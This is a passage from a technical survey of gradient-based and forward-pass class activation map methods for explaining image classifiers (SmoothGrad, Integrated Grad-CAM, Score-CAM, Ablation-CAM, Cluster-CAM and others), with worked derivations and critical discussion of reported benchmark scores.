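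In a CAM architecture, the tension largely disappears. The weights are fixed, so before ReLU and rescaling, the change in the map is

$$L(x')-L(x)=\sum_k w_k\big(A^k(x')-A^k(x)\big).$$

The change in a Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50 shows exactly how much each location's contribution to the score has changed. An unstable map therefore accurately reflects an unstable network, and a method that made the map steadier would hide part of that change.

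In other networks, the weights may also contribute to the change in the map. A researcher can check by combining the weights from the original image with the feature maps from the disturbed one, which shows how much of the change comes from the feature maps. The reverse combination shows how much comes from the weights. If the weights change sharply while the feature maps and class score barely change, the cause is probably gradient noise, which smoothing the gradient could reduce.

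## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image

If gradient noise makes a map unstable, an obvious remedy is to compute the gradient for many slightly different images and average the results. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues developed for saliency maps, does this with random noise. The program adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, computes the map for the noisy copy, and repeats both steps $n$ times with fresh noise. The finished map is the average:

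$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_c(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $M_c(x)$ is the map for class $c$ and image $x$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Each copy needs its own forward and backward pass, so 50 copies take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, and the improvement was greatest when the object stood against a uniform background. They accepted that noisy gradients might not be the cause, since added noise could affect some textures more than others. A numerical test would need a control, such as a plain gradient map blurred to the same smoothness, because ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps.

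### How many copies

For one pixel, write the gradient in copy $i$ as $m+e_i$, where $m$ is the average over all possible noisy copies and $e_i$ is a random deviation with variance $s^2$. The program draws the noise independently for each copy, so the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m+e_i)\Big)=\frac{1}{n^2}\,n s^2=\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

The standard deviation of the average is therefore $s/\sqrt n$, and halving it takes four times as many passes. It is 20% of $s$ with 25 copies, and reducing it to 10% takes 100 copies. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies, where the standard deviation is about 14% of $s$.

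Averaging over more copies brings the result closer to $m$, but $m$ may not be a good explanation because it still includes any steady gradient on the background.

### How much noise

Averaging changes nothing if the noise is so weak that all the copies stay in the same linear region of a ReLU network as the original image. If the noise is very strong, most of the gradients come from images that barely resemble the original.

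The one-input network used earlier to illustrate jumps in the gradient shows both problems. Its gradient is 0 below $x=0$, 1 between 0 and 0.01, −2 between 0.01 and 0.02, and 2 above 0.02. The table gives the average gradient over an unlimited number of noisy copies of the input.

| Noise $\sigma$ | At $x=0.005$ | At $x=0.015$ | At $x=0.025$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
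| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With $\sigma=0.01$, the misleading jumps disappear and the averages follow the broad shape of the score, which is nearly flat at first and then rises. With $\sigma=1$, the result is close to 1 everywhere, which is the average of the gradients far to the left (0) and far to the right (2). It gives almost no information about the score's behaviour near these three points.

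For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, but say the best level depends on the image. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) tested a much wider range on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their method, SmoothTaylor, multiplies each copy's gradient by the difference between the original image and the copy before averaging. To score a map, they took the 30 squares of 15×15 pixels that it ranked highest, replaced them one at a time with random values, and measured the area under the curve of the class score, where lower is better. The table shows results for 100 copies, with $\sigma$ in units of the normalised pixel values.

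| Noise $\sigma$ | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23.45 | 23.00 |
| 0.01 | 23.90 | 23.46 |
| 0.1 | 22.03 | 21.44 |
| 0.3 | 21.24 | 20.83 |
| 0.5 | 21.25 | 21.00 |
| 1 | 21.88 | 22.16 |
| 2 | 23.54 | 24.48 |

Moderate noise works best on both networks. Goh and colleagues attribute the poor scores at the top of the table to the linear regions described above. They are probably right, but linear regions harm SmoothTaylor more than they would harm SmoothGrad. When the gradient is the same in every copy, SmoothGrad returns the plain gradient, while SmoothTaylor multiplies it by random differences that average to zero, so its map is mostly sampling error. The table is therefore only indirect evidence about how SmoothGrad behaves with weak noise.

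The number of copies mattered less than the noise level. With $\sigma=0.5$ on DenseNet-121, the score improved from 21.74 with 10 copies to 21.25 with 100, and then only to 21.13 with 200.

Goh and colleagues also searched for the best noise level for each image separately, which improved the scores to 19.55 and 19.30. Some improvement was guaranteed, because they chose each noise level to minimise the same score they reported. The search is also slow, because each noise level tried requires 150 gradients for the map and about 1,500 forward passes for the score.

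### The gradient of a smoothed model

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, worked out what the average contains. For a single pixel with gradient $g(x)$, Taylor's theorem gives

$$g(x+\varepsilon)=g(x)+\varepsilon g'(x)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}g''(x)+\frac{\varepsilon^3}{6}g'''(x)+\frac{\varepsilon^4}{24}g''''(x)+\dots$$

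Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the odd powers of $\varepsilon$ average to zero. The average of $\varepsilon^2$ is $\sigma^2$ and that of $\varepsilon^4$ is $3\sigma^4$. With many copies, the SmoothGrad result therefore approaches

$$g(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}g''(x)+\frac{\sigma^4}{8}g''''(x)+\dots$$

With many pixels, the second term becomes a sum over all of them, so noise on one pixel also changes the result for others. The average still contains the full original gradient, plus terms that grow with the noise and with the gradient's curvature.

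Seo and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth, because no term in the series corresponds to smoothing. This goes too far, since the smoothing is in the sum of the series. Let $S_\sigma(x)$ be the average class score over all noisy copies of $x$. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average, so

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla S_\sigma(x).$$

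SmoothGrad thus estimates the exact gradient of another model, whose score at each image is the original network's average score in the neighbourhood.

The series also assumes that the score has higher derivatives everywhere, which the equation for $S_\sigma$ does not require. The score of a ReLU network does not have them everywhere, and Torop, Masoomi and colleagues note that its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. In the one-input example, every added term is zero at $x=0.015$, so the series gives −2 for any amount of noise, although the true average at $\sigma=0.01$ is 0.09. Seo and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that neural networks can closely approximate smooth functions.

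It is easy to check whether the smoothed model approximates the real one well, because the program has already computed the class score of every noisy copy. If the network gives most copies the same class as the original image, with similar confidence, the two models roughly agree around that image. If confidence drops sharply, the map shows how the network responds to noise. Mandal and colleagues' plant-disease classifier, which is sensitive to noise, would need much weaker noise than a network trained on noisy images.

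Seo and colleagues also analysed VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients across the copies instead of their average. They showed that it depends only on higher derivatives, not on the size of the gradient, so a pixel with a large but constant gradient gets a value of zero. This makes VarGrad an odd measure of importance, but it is useful for measuring how much a gradient fluctuates before using computation to smooth it.

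### Smooth Grad-CAM++

Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Grad-CAM++*, applied the idea to class activation maps. Their program makes $n$ noisy copies of the image and averages the first, second and third derivatives of the output with respect to each cell of the feature maps. If $\bar D_1$, $\bar D_2$ and $\bar D_3$ are these averages for cell $(i,j)$ of map $k$, the Grad-CAM++ weight becomes

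$$\alpha_k=\sum_{i,j}\beta^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\bar D_1),\qquad \beta^k_{ij}=\frac{\bar D_2}{2\bar D_2+\bar D_3\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}.$$

Omeiza and colleagues print $\bar D_1$ in the numerator of $\beta^k_{ij}$, which is probably a misprint, because Grad-CAM++ has the second derivative there. The feature maps $A^k$ come from the original image, so the noise affects only the weights. The method needs $n$ forward and $n$ backward passes, plus a forward pass for the original image.

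There is little evidence that the averaging helps. Omeiza and colleagues report no scores and show only a few example maps from VGG-16, with $n=5$ and $\sigma=0.3$. These maps cover more of a dog and more of a water bird's legs than Grad-CAM++ maps do, which makes them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. Averaging five copies also leaves 45% of the standard deviation of a single copy, so a second run with fresh noise could give a visibly different map.

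### Where averaging the gradient changes nothing

The gradient at the last feature maps can vary between noisy copies in VGG-16, but in a CAM architecture such as ResNet-50 it is the same for every copy. So in such an architecture, Grad-CAM with averaged gradients gives exactly the same map as ordinary Grad-CAM for any $n$ and $\sigma$. Likewise, Smooth Grad-CAM++ gives the same map as Grad-CAM++.

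The result does change if the program averages the finished maps instead of the gradients. Before ReLU and rescaling, the average map is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L^c(x+\varepsilon_i)=\sum_k\frac{w_k^c}{Z}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}A^k(x+\varepsilon_i)\Big).$$

The weights are the same as in the original map, and only the feature maps differ. So two programs that both offer "smoothed Grad-CAM" can behave very differently on the same ResNet-50, depending on what they average.

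Averaged feature maps can also be positive where the original feature map is 0. Suppose the input to a cell's ReLU is −0.5, so the cell is 0 in the original map. If noise in the image gives this input a standard deviation of 1, the cell is positive in about 31% of the copies and its average value is 0.2. The smoothed map may highlight that location even though it contributed nothing to the original score.

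### Integrated Grad-CAM

Noisy copies are of little help against saturation. In the earlier example, the score $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=3$, even noise with $\sigma=1$ gives an average gradient of only 0.02. Integrated Grad-CAM, by Sattarzadeh and colleagues, instead averages along a path from a baseline image $I'$, usually black, to the image $I$. The point at a fraction $t$ of the way is $\gamma(t)=I'+t(I-I')$, which for a black baseline is simply a darker copy of the image. With $m$ steps, the map is

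$$M^c=\frac1m\sum_{s=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\Big[\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big]_{\gamma(s/m)}\big(A^k(\gamma(s/m))-A^k(I')\big)\Big).$$

At each step, the program computes Grad-CAM weights for a darker copy of the image and applies them to the difference between that copy's feature maps and the baseline's. Sattarzadeh and colleagues used 50 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, and found that any number from 20 to 200 gave similar results.

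*Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) describes the method as an average of Grad-CAM maps along the path. This is strictly true only if the baseline's feature maps are blank, because the formula subtracts them.

Integrated Grad-CAM reduces the effect of saturation without removing it. Suppose two features rise from 0 to 3 along the path, and each adds 1 point to the score. The first adds its point evenly as it rises from 0 to 1 and then saturates, while the second adds its point evenly over the whole path. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature's final value by its final gradient, which gives 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second. Integrated Grad-CAM gives 1/6 and 1/2, so the saturated feature appears in the map at a third of the strength of an equally important one. This happens because the formula multiplies each gradient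 by the feature's total change so far, which is still small when the saturated feature affects the score. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's change at that step, and summing over the steps, would give both features a value of 1.

The reported gains are mostly small. Sattarzadeh and colleagues tested two networks on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. They kept only the top 15% of pixels to calculate Average Drop and Average Increase. "Energy in object" is the share of the map's brightness that falls on the object. For an object of n pixels, "top pixels in object" is the share of the map's n brightest pixels that fall on the object. All values are percentages.

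| Network | Score | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Average Drop | 49.47 | 60.63 | 47.96 |
| VGG-16 | Average Increase | 31.08 | 23.89 | 31.47 |
| VGG-16 | Energy in object | 55.44 | 46.29 | 55.94 |
| VGG-16 | Top pixels in object | 51.70 | 55.59 | 55.60 |
| ResNet-50 | Average Drop | 35.80 | 41.77 | 34.49 |
| ResNet-50 | Average Increase | 36.58 | 32.15 | 36.84 |
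| ResNet-50 | Energy in object | 60.08 | 47.78 | 60.41 |
| ResNet-50 | Top pixels in object | 60.25 | 58.66 | 61.94 |

Integrated Grad-CAM has the best value in every row, but Sattarzadeh and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If each image counts once, its gains over Grad-CAM in Average Increase equal about 19 images for VGG-16 and 13 for ResNet-50. Its largest gain over Grad-CAM, 3.9 points in the share of top pixels on VGG-16, only matches the Grad-CAM++ result.

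The ResNet-50 results also cast doubt on the explanation for the gains. The class score of a ResNet-50 cannot saturate with respect to the last feature maps, so integrating its gradient has no saturation to correct. Yet Average Drop improved by 1.3 points, almost as much as the 1.5 points on VGG-16. If the program took gradients of the class score, the whole ResNet-50 gain must come from averaging the feature maps over darker copies and subtracting the baseline. Some of the VGG-16 gain may come from the same steps. A simple control would keep the original Grad-CAM weights and average only the feature maps along the path.

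### Variants from 2025 and 2026

In *GIG-CAM+M*, Gao, Miao and Zhang (2025) build a class activation map on guided integrated gradients, which replace the straight path with one chosen step by step, starting with the pixels to which the output is least sensitive. They also combine several image scales. They report Average Drops of 22.59% and 17.04% and Average Increases of 31.00% and 21.95%, the best among the methods they compared. These drops are lower than those of Integrated Grad-CAM, but the two studies are not directly comparable because the drop depends on the network, the images and how much of each image the test hides.

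SSG-CAM (2026) uses smoothed second-order gradients, which measure how the gradient changes. Eshghi and colleagues say the method addresses both saturation and the need to choose a layer by hand. It selects and combines feature maps from several layers by differential evolution, a search that repeatedly mixes candidate solutions and keeps the better ones, so it takes more computation than a single-layer map. Its tests cover object localisation, segmentation and finding lesions in biomedical images, so they measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

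True second derivatives of the class score are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so a method that uses them needs smoothing. They also do not automatically solve saturation, because both the gradient and its rate of change are zero where the score is flat. At the last layer of a CAM architecture, the second derivative of the class score is exactly zero for every noisy copy, so smoothing cannot help. Second-order information in such a network would have to come from earlier layers or from a different target, such as the softmax probability.

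## Replacing gradients with forward passes, and grouping channels to save them

SmoothGrad and Integrated Grad-CAM average many gradients. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM replace gradients with forward passes, but they need one for each channel, and the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048.

### Score-CAM: feature maps as masks

Score-CAM first runs the network on the image and stores the feature maps. It enlarges each map to the size of the image and rescales its values to run from 0 to 1. Multiplying the image by this mask darkens the regions where the map is low. The program then runs the network on the masked image and compares the class score with that of a baseline image, such as a black one. If $U^k$ is the enlarged map, $X$ the image and $X_b$ the baseline, the channel weight is

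$$\alpha_k^c=S_c(X\odot H^k)-S_c(X_b),\qquad H^k=\frac{U^k-\min U^k}{\max U^k-\min U^k}.$$

In the earlier image of four patches, confidence in "dog" is 0.2 with everything hidden. The top left patch adds 0.4, the top right adds 0.3, the bottom left adds nothing, and the cat at the bottom right subtracts 0.1. A feature map with the value 3 in both upper patches and 0 elsewhere becomes a mask that shows only the upper half. Confidence rises to 0.9, and the map's weight is the increase, 0.7. A map that is active only on the cat gives a confidence of 0.1 and a weight of −0.1. The weighted sum is positive in the upper half and negative on the cat, so ReLU removes the cat.

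The choice of baseline can change the sign of a weight. Feng, Ji and colleagues (2024) write in *Cluster-CAM* that the baseline can be the input image itself, which has a confidence of 0.8 in this example. A map covering only the top left patch, the best evidence for "dog", gives a confidence of 0.6. Its weight would be 0.4 with a black baseline but −0.2 with the input image as the baseline.

For 2,048 channels, Score-CAM needs 2,050 forward passes: one to obtain the feature maps, one for the baseline and one for each channel's masked image.

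As in the deletion test, the score may be low because the darkened image is unfamiliar to the model. The weights also depend on how the program rescales the maps. Suppose a feature map has the nearly uniform values 10, 9, 9 and 9. The formula above turns it into the mask 1, 0, 0, 0, which hides three patches and gives a weight of 0.4. Dividing by the largest value would instead produce the mask 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, which hides almost nothing and gives a weight of 0.58. Neither choice is obviously right. The variant IS-CAM averages the score over several strengths of the same mask, which makes the weight depend less on any one strength but requires more passes.

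Li, Li and colleagues (2022) point out another weakness in *FD-CAM*, which is that Score-CAM may not separate two animals in a picture if the network gives "dog" 97% and "cat" 0.7%, because masking may hardly change the score for "cat". Such small changes are a problem only if the darkening itself moves the score by a similar amount, since rescaling the finished map removes any factor that all the weights share.

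### Ablation-CAM: removing one channel

Ablation-CAM leaves the image alone and sets one feature map to zero. The weight is the relative fall in the class score:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{S_c-S_c^{(k)}}{S_c},$$

where $S_c^{(k)}$ is the score without channel $k$. If the score falls from 4 to 3, the weight is 0.25.

With 2,048 channels, this takes 2,049 passes. Each pass can take much less computation than a Score-CAM pass, because the program can start from the stored feature maps and run only the later layers. In ResNet-50, those layers are a spatial average and one linear layer.

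In a CAM architecture, the passes are unnecessary. Removing channel $k$ lowers the score by the classifier weight times the channel's average $\bar A^k$, so

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{w_k^c\,\bar A^k}{S_c}.$$

A program can calculate all 2,048 weights from a single forward pass. Ablation-CAM does not reduce to CAM, because each weight in the formula contains the extra factor $\bar A^k$. Suppose that two channels have 2×2 maps with one nonzero cell each. Channel 1 has the value 4 at the top left and a classifier weight of 1, and channel 2 has the value 2 at the bottom right and a classifier weight of 2. Each channel adds 1 to the class score of 2, and CAM shows the two corners equally bright. Ablation-CAM gives both channels a weight of 0.5, so the bottom-right corner (0.5×2 = 1) is half as bright as the top-left corner (0.5×4 = 2).

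Ablation-CAM multiplies a channel's whole contribution by its feature map, even though the contribution already reflects how strong that map is. Dividing each weight by the channel's average would correct this double counting and recover the CAM map without any more forward passes.

Dividing by the class score can also reverse the signs of the channel weights. In the first worked example, a network with classifier weights of −2 and 1 had a score of −1 for "dog". Removing the first map raises the score to 1, which gives a weight of (−1 − 1)/(−1) = 2. Removing the second lowers the score to −2, which gives a weight of −1. Both signs are wrong, and the finished map is brightest at the top left, where the evidence against "dog" is strongest. Leaving out the division solves this, and changes nothing when the score is positive, because the divisor is the same for all channels. Explaining the probability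 instead of the score would also avoid the problem, because a probability is never negative.

### When channels do the same job

Removing one channel may have no effect on the score because another channel supplies the same evidence. In the earlier example, where the score was the smaller of $x_1+x_2$ and 1, removing either input changed nothing. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, therefore propose using each channel's Shapley value as its weight. In that example, the input added first raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each input a Shapley value of 0.5.

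Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for hundreds of channels because there are too many possible orders. Jung and Oh estimated them from 10,000 random orders and used these estimates as a reference for other methods' weights. They also proposed a fast approximation, LIFT-CAM, which needs one modified backward pass. It uses DeepLIFT, an existing technique that sends back the difference between each unit's value and its value when the feature maps are zero. For the saturated score $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=3$, the gradient is 0, but DeepLIFT gives $x$ its full contribution of 1.

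For VGG-16, the table shows how closely each method's weights matched the reference on 500 ImageNet images, and the insertion and deletion scores on 1,000. A similarity of 1 means the weights are proportional to the reference.

| Method | Similarity to Shapley weights | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.4427 | 0.0891 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.4345 | 0.1002 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.4685 | 0.0873 |
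| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.4712 | 0.0866 |

Ablation-CAM comes very close to the reference, so joint effects among the channels of VGG-16's last layer seem modest. The similarity was lower on PASCAL VOC, at 0.888. Jung and Oh attribute the remaining error to Ablation-CAM's weights not adding up to the class score. Dividing all the weights by the same score cannot cause this error, because cosine similarity ignores a common factor, so the error must come from channels that can substitute for each other or depend on each other.

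Grad-CAM's low similarity to the Shapley values is weaker evidence against it than it seems. In a CAM architecture, a channel's Shapley value is $w_k^c\bar A^k$, while its Grad-CAM weight is proportional to $w_k^c$, so the similarity would usually be below 1 even though Grad-CAM's map divides the score exactly among the positions. The insertion and deletion scores are better evidence. On both, Score-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM despite its hundreds of extra forward passes, while Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM did better.

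FD-CAM, by Li and colleagues, deals with redundancy by switching off similar channels together. For each channel, it finds the 5% of channels whose maps are most similar in shape, about 26 of the 512 in VGG-16's last layer. It measures how far the score falls without this group and how high the score is with only this group, then averages the two. Each channel has its own group, so grouping doesn't reduce the number of forward passes. FD-CAM needs two per channel, compared with one for Ablation-CAM.

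The final FD-CAM weight also includes a gradient. It is $\hat g_k e^{\hat s_k}-0.5$, where $\hat g_k$ is the Grad-CAM weight and $\hat s_k$ the switching score, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. The channel with the smallest Grad-CAM weight has $\hat g_k=0$, so it always gets −0.5, whatever its switching score. If the other gradients are positive and that channel is saturated, the formula ignores the importance measured by the forward passes.

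Li and colleagues report that, on 2,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16, FD-CAM scored 0.5534 on insertion and 0.1001 on deletion, against 0.5502 and 0.1013 for Ablation-CAM. Without confidence intervals, these differences are too small to be strong evidence that either method is better.

### Eigen-CAM and GFR-CAM: no gradient and no class

Eshghi and colleagues define gradient-free methods broadly, as those that use forward scores, removal, masks, clustering or principal component analysis (PCA) without relying on gradients. Eigen-CAM belongs to this group, but unlike Score-CAM, it needs only one forward pass and does not use the class score.

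Eigen-CAM treats the feature maps as a table with one row per channel and one column per position. For ResNet-50 with a 7×7 grid, the table has 2,048 rows and 49 columns. PCA finds the combination of channels that captures the most variation across the positions, and the map shows the strength of this combination at each position. If $F$ is the table and $v_1$ is the leading eigenvector of $FF^\top$, the map is $F^\top v_1$.

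The two feature maps of the first worked example were (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 3), which gives

$$FF^\top=\begin{pmatrix}10&1\\1&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading eigenvector gives both channels the same weight, so the map is proportional to (3, 2, 0, 3). The calculation does not use the classifier weights, so Eigen-CAM draws the same map for every class, whether those weights are 2 and 1, −2 and 1, or random numbers. The method assumes that the network bases its decision on the strongest pattern in the features. This assumption is plausible for a photograph of one large object, but it fails when the network uses a weak feature or the picture contains several objects.

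Safavigerdini, Yaghooti and colleagues designed *GFR-CAM* (2025) to extract several maps from the same features. The first map is analogous to Eigen-CAM's. The method then subtracts what the first combination of features explains, finds the strongest combination in the remainder, and repeats. In their examples, the second and third maps highlight other objects or separate parts of one object, such as a lizard's head and limbs. Safavigerdini and colleagues say that later PCA components tend to be noise, whereas their procedure, Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, isolates distinct concepts.

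In the version that they recommend, the two procedures are the same. Let $C$ be the matrix $E[xx^\top]$, where $x$ holds the channel values at one position, and let $\lambda_1$ be its largest eigenvalue, with eigenvector $v_1$. With linear functions, the subtraction replaces $x$ by $x-v_1(v_1^\top x)$. The new matrix is

$$C-\lambda_1v_1v_1^\top,$$

and its leading eigenvector is the second eigenvector of $C$, which is the second component of PCA. Safavigerdini and colleagues also tried products of two or three components, which would go beyond PCA. They settled on the linear version because it offered the best balance of quality and time, at 0.45 seconds per image against 0.91 and 2.21.

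The reported scores for the second map on a Swin Transformer nevertheless differ, with an Average Drop of 80.43% for GFR-CAM and 91.31% for Eigen-CAM. If the programs follow the formulas, the difference must come from other steps, such as whether the program first subtracts each channel's mean. The sign of the eigenvector could also matter. In the example above, the second eigenvector gives the channels opposite weights, and its map is proportional to (3, 0, 0, −3). Reversing the signs gives an equally valid solution, (−3, 0, 0, 3). After rescaling to 0 to 1, the first map highlights the top left and the second highlights the bottom right.

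Safavigerdini and colleagues tested GFR-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet images using ResNet-50. Its first map had an Average Drop of 11.17%, against 12.73% for Grad-CAM, and an Average Increase of 43.31%, against 41.97%. Two inconsistencies make these results less credible. The paper reports an ADCC of 20.27 for GFR-CAM, but calculating it from the reported average drop, coherency and complexity gives about 82. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should also produce identical maps at the last layer of ResNet-50, yet the paper reports a coherency of 88.12 for Grad-CAM and 61.74 for HiResCAM.

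### Opti-CAM: searching for the best mask

Like Score-CAM, Opti-CAM masks the image, but it combines all the feature maps into a single mask instead of testing the channels one by one. It uses gradients to adjust the channel weights so that the masked image gets the highest possible score for the class. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so the amount of computation depends on the number of steps, not the number of channels.

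Calling Opti-CAM "gradient-free" would be misleading, because its mask acts on the pixels and the gradient has to pass from the score back through the entire network to the image. On ResNet-50, this exposes Opti-CAM to jumps in the gradient that Grad-CAM avoids at the last layer. A search may tolerate these jumps better than a method that relies on a single gradient, because better steps can follow a bad one.

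The search also aims at nearly the same quantity that Average Drop measures, so deletion would be a more independent test of Opti-CAM's maps.

### Cluster-CAM: one mask per group

Neighbouring filters often respond to similar things, so testing each one separately wastes forward passes. An earlier method, Group-CAM, therefore combines the channels into groups and scores one mask per group. According to Feng and colleagues, it does not control which channels it groups together. Their method, Cluster-CAM, groups channels whose feature maps are similar.

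The simpler version groups the feature maps with K-means clustering. It assigns the maps to $Q$ groups at random and computes each group's average map. It then moves every map to the group with the closest average, recomputes the averages, and repeats both steps until no map changes group.

The other version, spectral clustering, starts by measuring the similarity of each pair of maps:

$$s_{ij}=e^{-\|A^i-A^j\|}.$$

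The method treats the channels as points in a network, where channels with more similar maps have stronger links and pairs with similarity below a threshold have none. It computes the eigenvectors of $D-W$, where $W$ contains the link strengths and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each channel's total link strength. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, apart from a constant one, give each channel a few coordinates that place strongly linked channels close together. K-means then groups the channels by these coordinates.

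Cluster-CAM uses the average map of each group as a mask and runs the network on each masked image. The group with the highest class score supplies the "cognition-base" map, and the group with the lowest supplies the "cognition-scissors" map. The heatmap is a weighted difference of the two:

$$L=\beta A^{\text{base}}-(1-\beta)A^{\text{scissors}},\qquad 0\le\beta\le1.$$

In a picture of an elkhound and a spaniel, the base map for "elkhound" covered both dogs and the scissors map covered only the spaniel. Subtracting the scissors map from the base map left the elkhound. When Feng and colleagues asked for "spaniel" instead, the two maps swapped roles.

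With six groups on VGG-16, Cluster-CAM needed six scoring passes and took 0.382 seconds per image, including 0.133 seconds for clustering. Score-CAM took 4.647 seconds and Ablation-CAM took 2.206. Feng and colleagues list 256 passes for each, although the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels. The table shows Average Drop and Average Increase, in percent, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet.

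| Method | VGG-16 drop | VGG-16 increase | ResNet-18 drop | ResNet-18 increase | InceptionV3 drop | InceptionV3 increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 17.94 | 19.15 | 19.32 | 23.47 | 15.12 | 25.39 |
| Ablation-CAM | 12.38 | 24.67 | 10.36 | 27.30 | 10.76 | 27.92 |
| Score-CAM | 12.21 | 25.48 | 9.46 | 28.75 | 11.20 | 27.16 |
| SC-SM CAM | 17.52 | 18.33 | 19.47 | 21.39 | 16.83 | 24.77 |
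| Cluster-CAM | 11.60 | 26.10 | 8.26 | 30.73 | 7.94 | 33.35 |

Cluster-CAM also had the best deletion score, 5.35 against 8.31 for Score-CAM, and the best insertion score, 39.10 against 36.26 for Ablation-CAM. Neither score depends on a map's brightness, so a brighter map cannot explain the whole advantage. Feng and colleagues' earlier method, SC-SM CAM, also clusters the channels but merges the groups without selecting any. Its poor results suggest that the selection matters, although they designed it for radar images with plain backgrounds.

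Feng and colleagues left LIFT-CAM out of these tests because they calculated that it would need about a million forward passes and ten minutes per image. But that estimate applies to Shapley values sampled over every cell of every feature map. Jung and Oh explain that LIFT-CAM itself needs a single backward pass, so the comparison omits a method that avoids saturation and should also be fast.

The two-map formula has its own weaknesses. With six groups, the heatmap leaves out four of them. The formula also always subtracts the group with the lowest score, even if that group supports the class. Suppose a blank image scores 0.2 and the groups score between 0.6 and 0.9. The lowest group raises the score by 0.4, but Cluster-CAM still subtracts it as if it were evidence against the class.

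One of the published examples may contain this error. For a guenon monkey, the base map marked the forehead and the scissors map marked the face. Feng and colleagues concluded that the face counts against "guenon", because the langur, a similar monkey, has a black face. But the face may only have been less useful than the forehead. Comparing the face's score with a blank image's score would show which explanation is right.

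The results also depend on the settings. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the number of groups and the number of eigenvectors need careful adjustment for different objects. They suggest an intermediate number of groups, but the best number for a picture of a beer was two. A user who tries several settings and keeps the most convincing map is selecting for plausibility over faithfulness.

### What a group has to have in common

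Grouping assumes that channels with similar maps deserve similar weights. In a CAM architecture, it is possible to write down the error exactly. For a group $G$ of $n$ channels, let $w_G$ be the average classifier weight and $A^G$ the average map. Then

$$\sum_{k\in G}w_kA^k=n\,w_GA^G+\sum_{k\in G}(w_k-w_G)(A^k-A^G).$$

The first term on the right is the best that a single weight for the group can achieve, and the second is the error. The error is zero if all the maps are identical or all the weights are equal. It is large when the maps differ in the same pattern as the weights. For example, two channels with values (4, 2) and (2, 4) and weights 1 and −1 add up to (2, −2), which is evidence for the class in the left position and against it in the right. Their average weight is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the map.

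The first term also contains the size of the group. Cluster-CAM uses average maps and leaves this factor out, so a group of 100 channels counts no more than a group of two.

The measure of similarity also affects which channels are grouped. By the distance that Cluster-CAM uses, the map (3, 0) is as far from (6, 0), which has the same shape, as from the empty map (0, 0). FD-CAM uses cosine similarity, which ignores strength and would group (3, 0) with (6, 0). Cosine similarity is better for finding channels that respond to the same place, but it may group a strong channel with one that hardly affects the score.

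### Recursive groups, selected channels and masked positions

Ablation-CAM++ removes channels in groups, which it forms recursively. Recursion saves passes only if the program stops splitting groups whose removal has no effect. If only 16 of 2,048 channels matter, a program that splits the channels in half repeatedly and stops early in this way needs at most 254 passes. If it instead continues down to single channels and removes every group once, it needs 4,094, about twice as many as Ablation-CAM.

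Removing a whole group reveals the importance of channels that can substitute for each other, which removing one channel at a time misses. But stopping the search early is risky when a group contains evidence both for and against the class. If one channel adds 3 to the score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, and the search would discard two of the most influential channels.

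gScoreCAM reduces the number of channels instead of grouping them. It uses gradients to pick the most promising channels and then weights only these with forward scores, as Score-CAM does. Eshghi and colleagues place it among the methods for large pretrained models such as CLIP. Selecting a tenth of 2,048 channels would reduce the number of masked images to about 205.

This protects the weights from gradient noise but not the choice of channels. A saturated channel has a gradient near zero, so the program may never test it. In a CAM architecture, ranking by the gradient alone would select the same channels for every image of a class, including channels whose maps are empty for a particular image. Multiplying each gradient by the channel's average activation before ranking would avoid selecting channels with empty maps.

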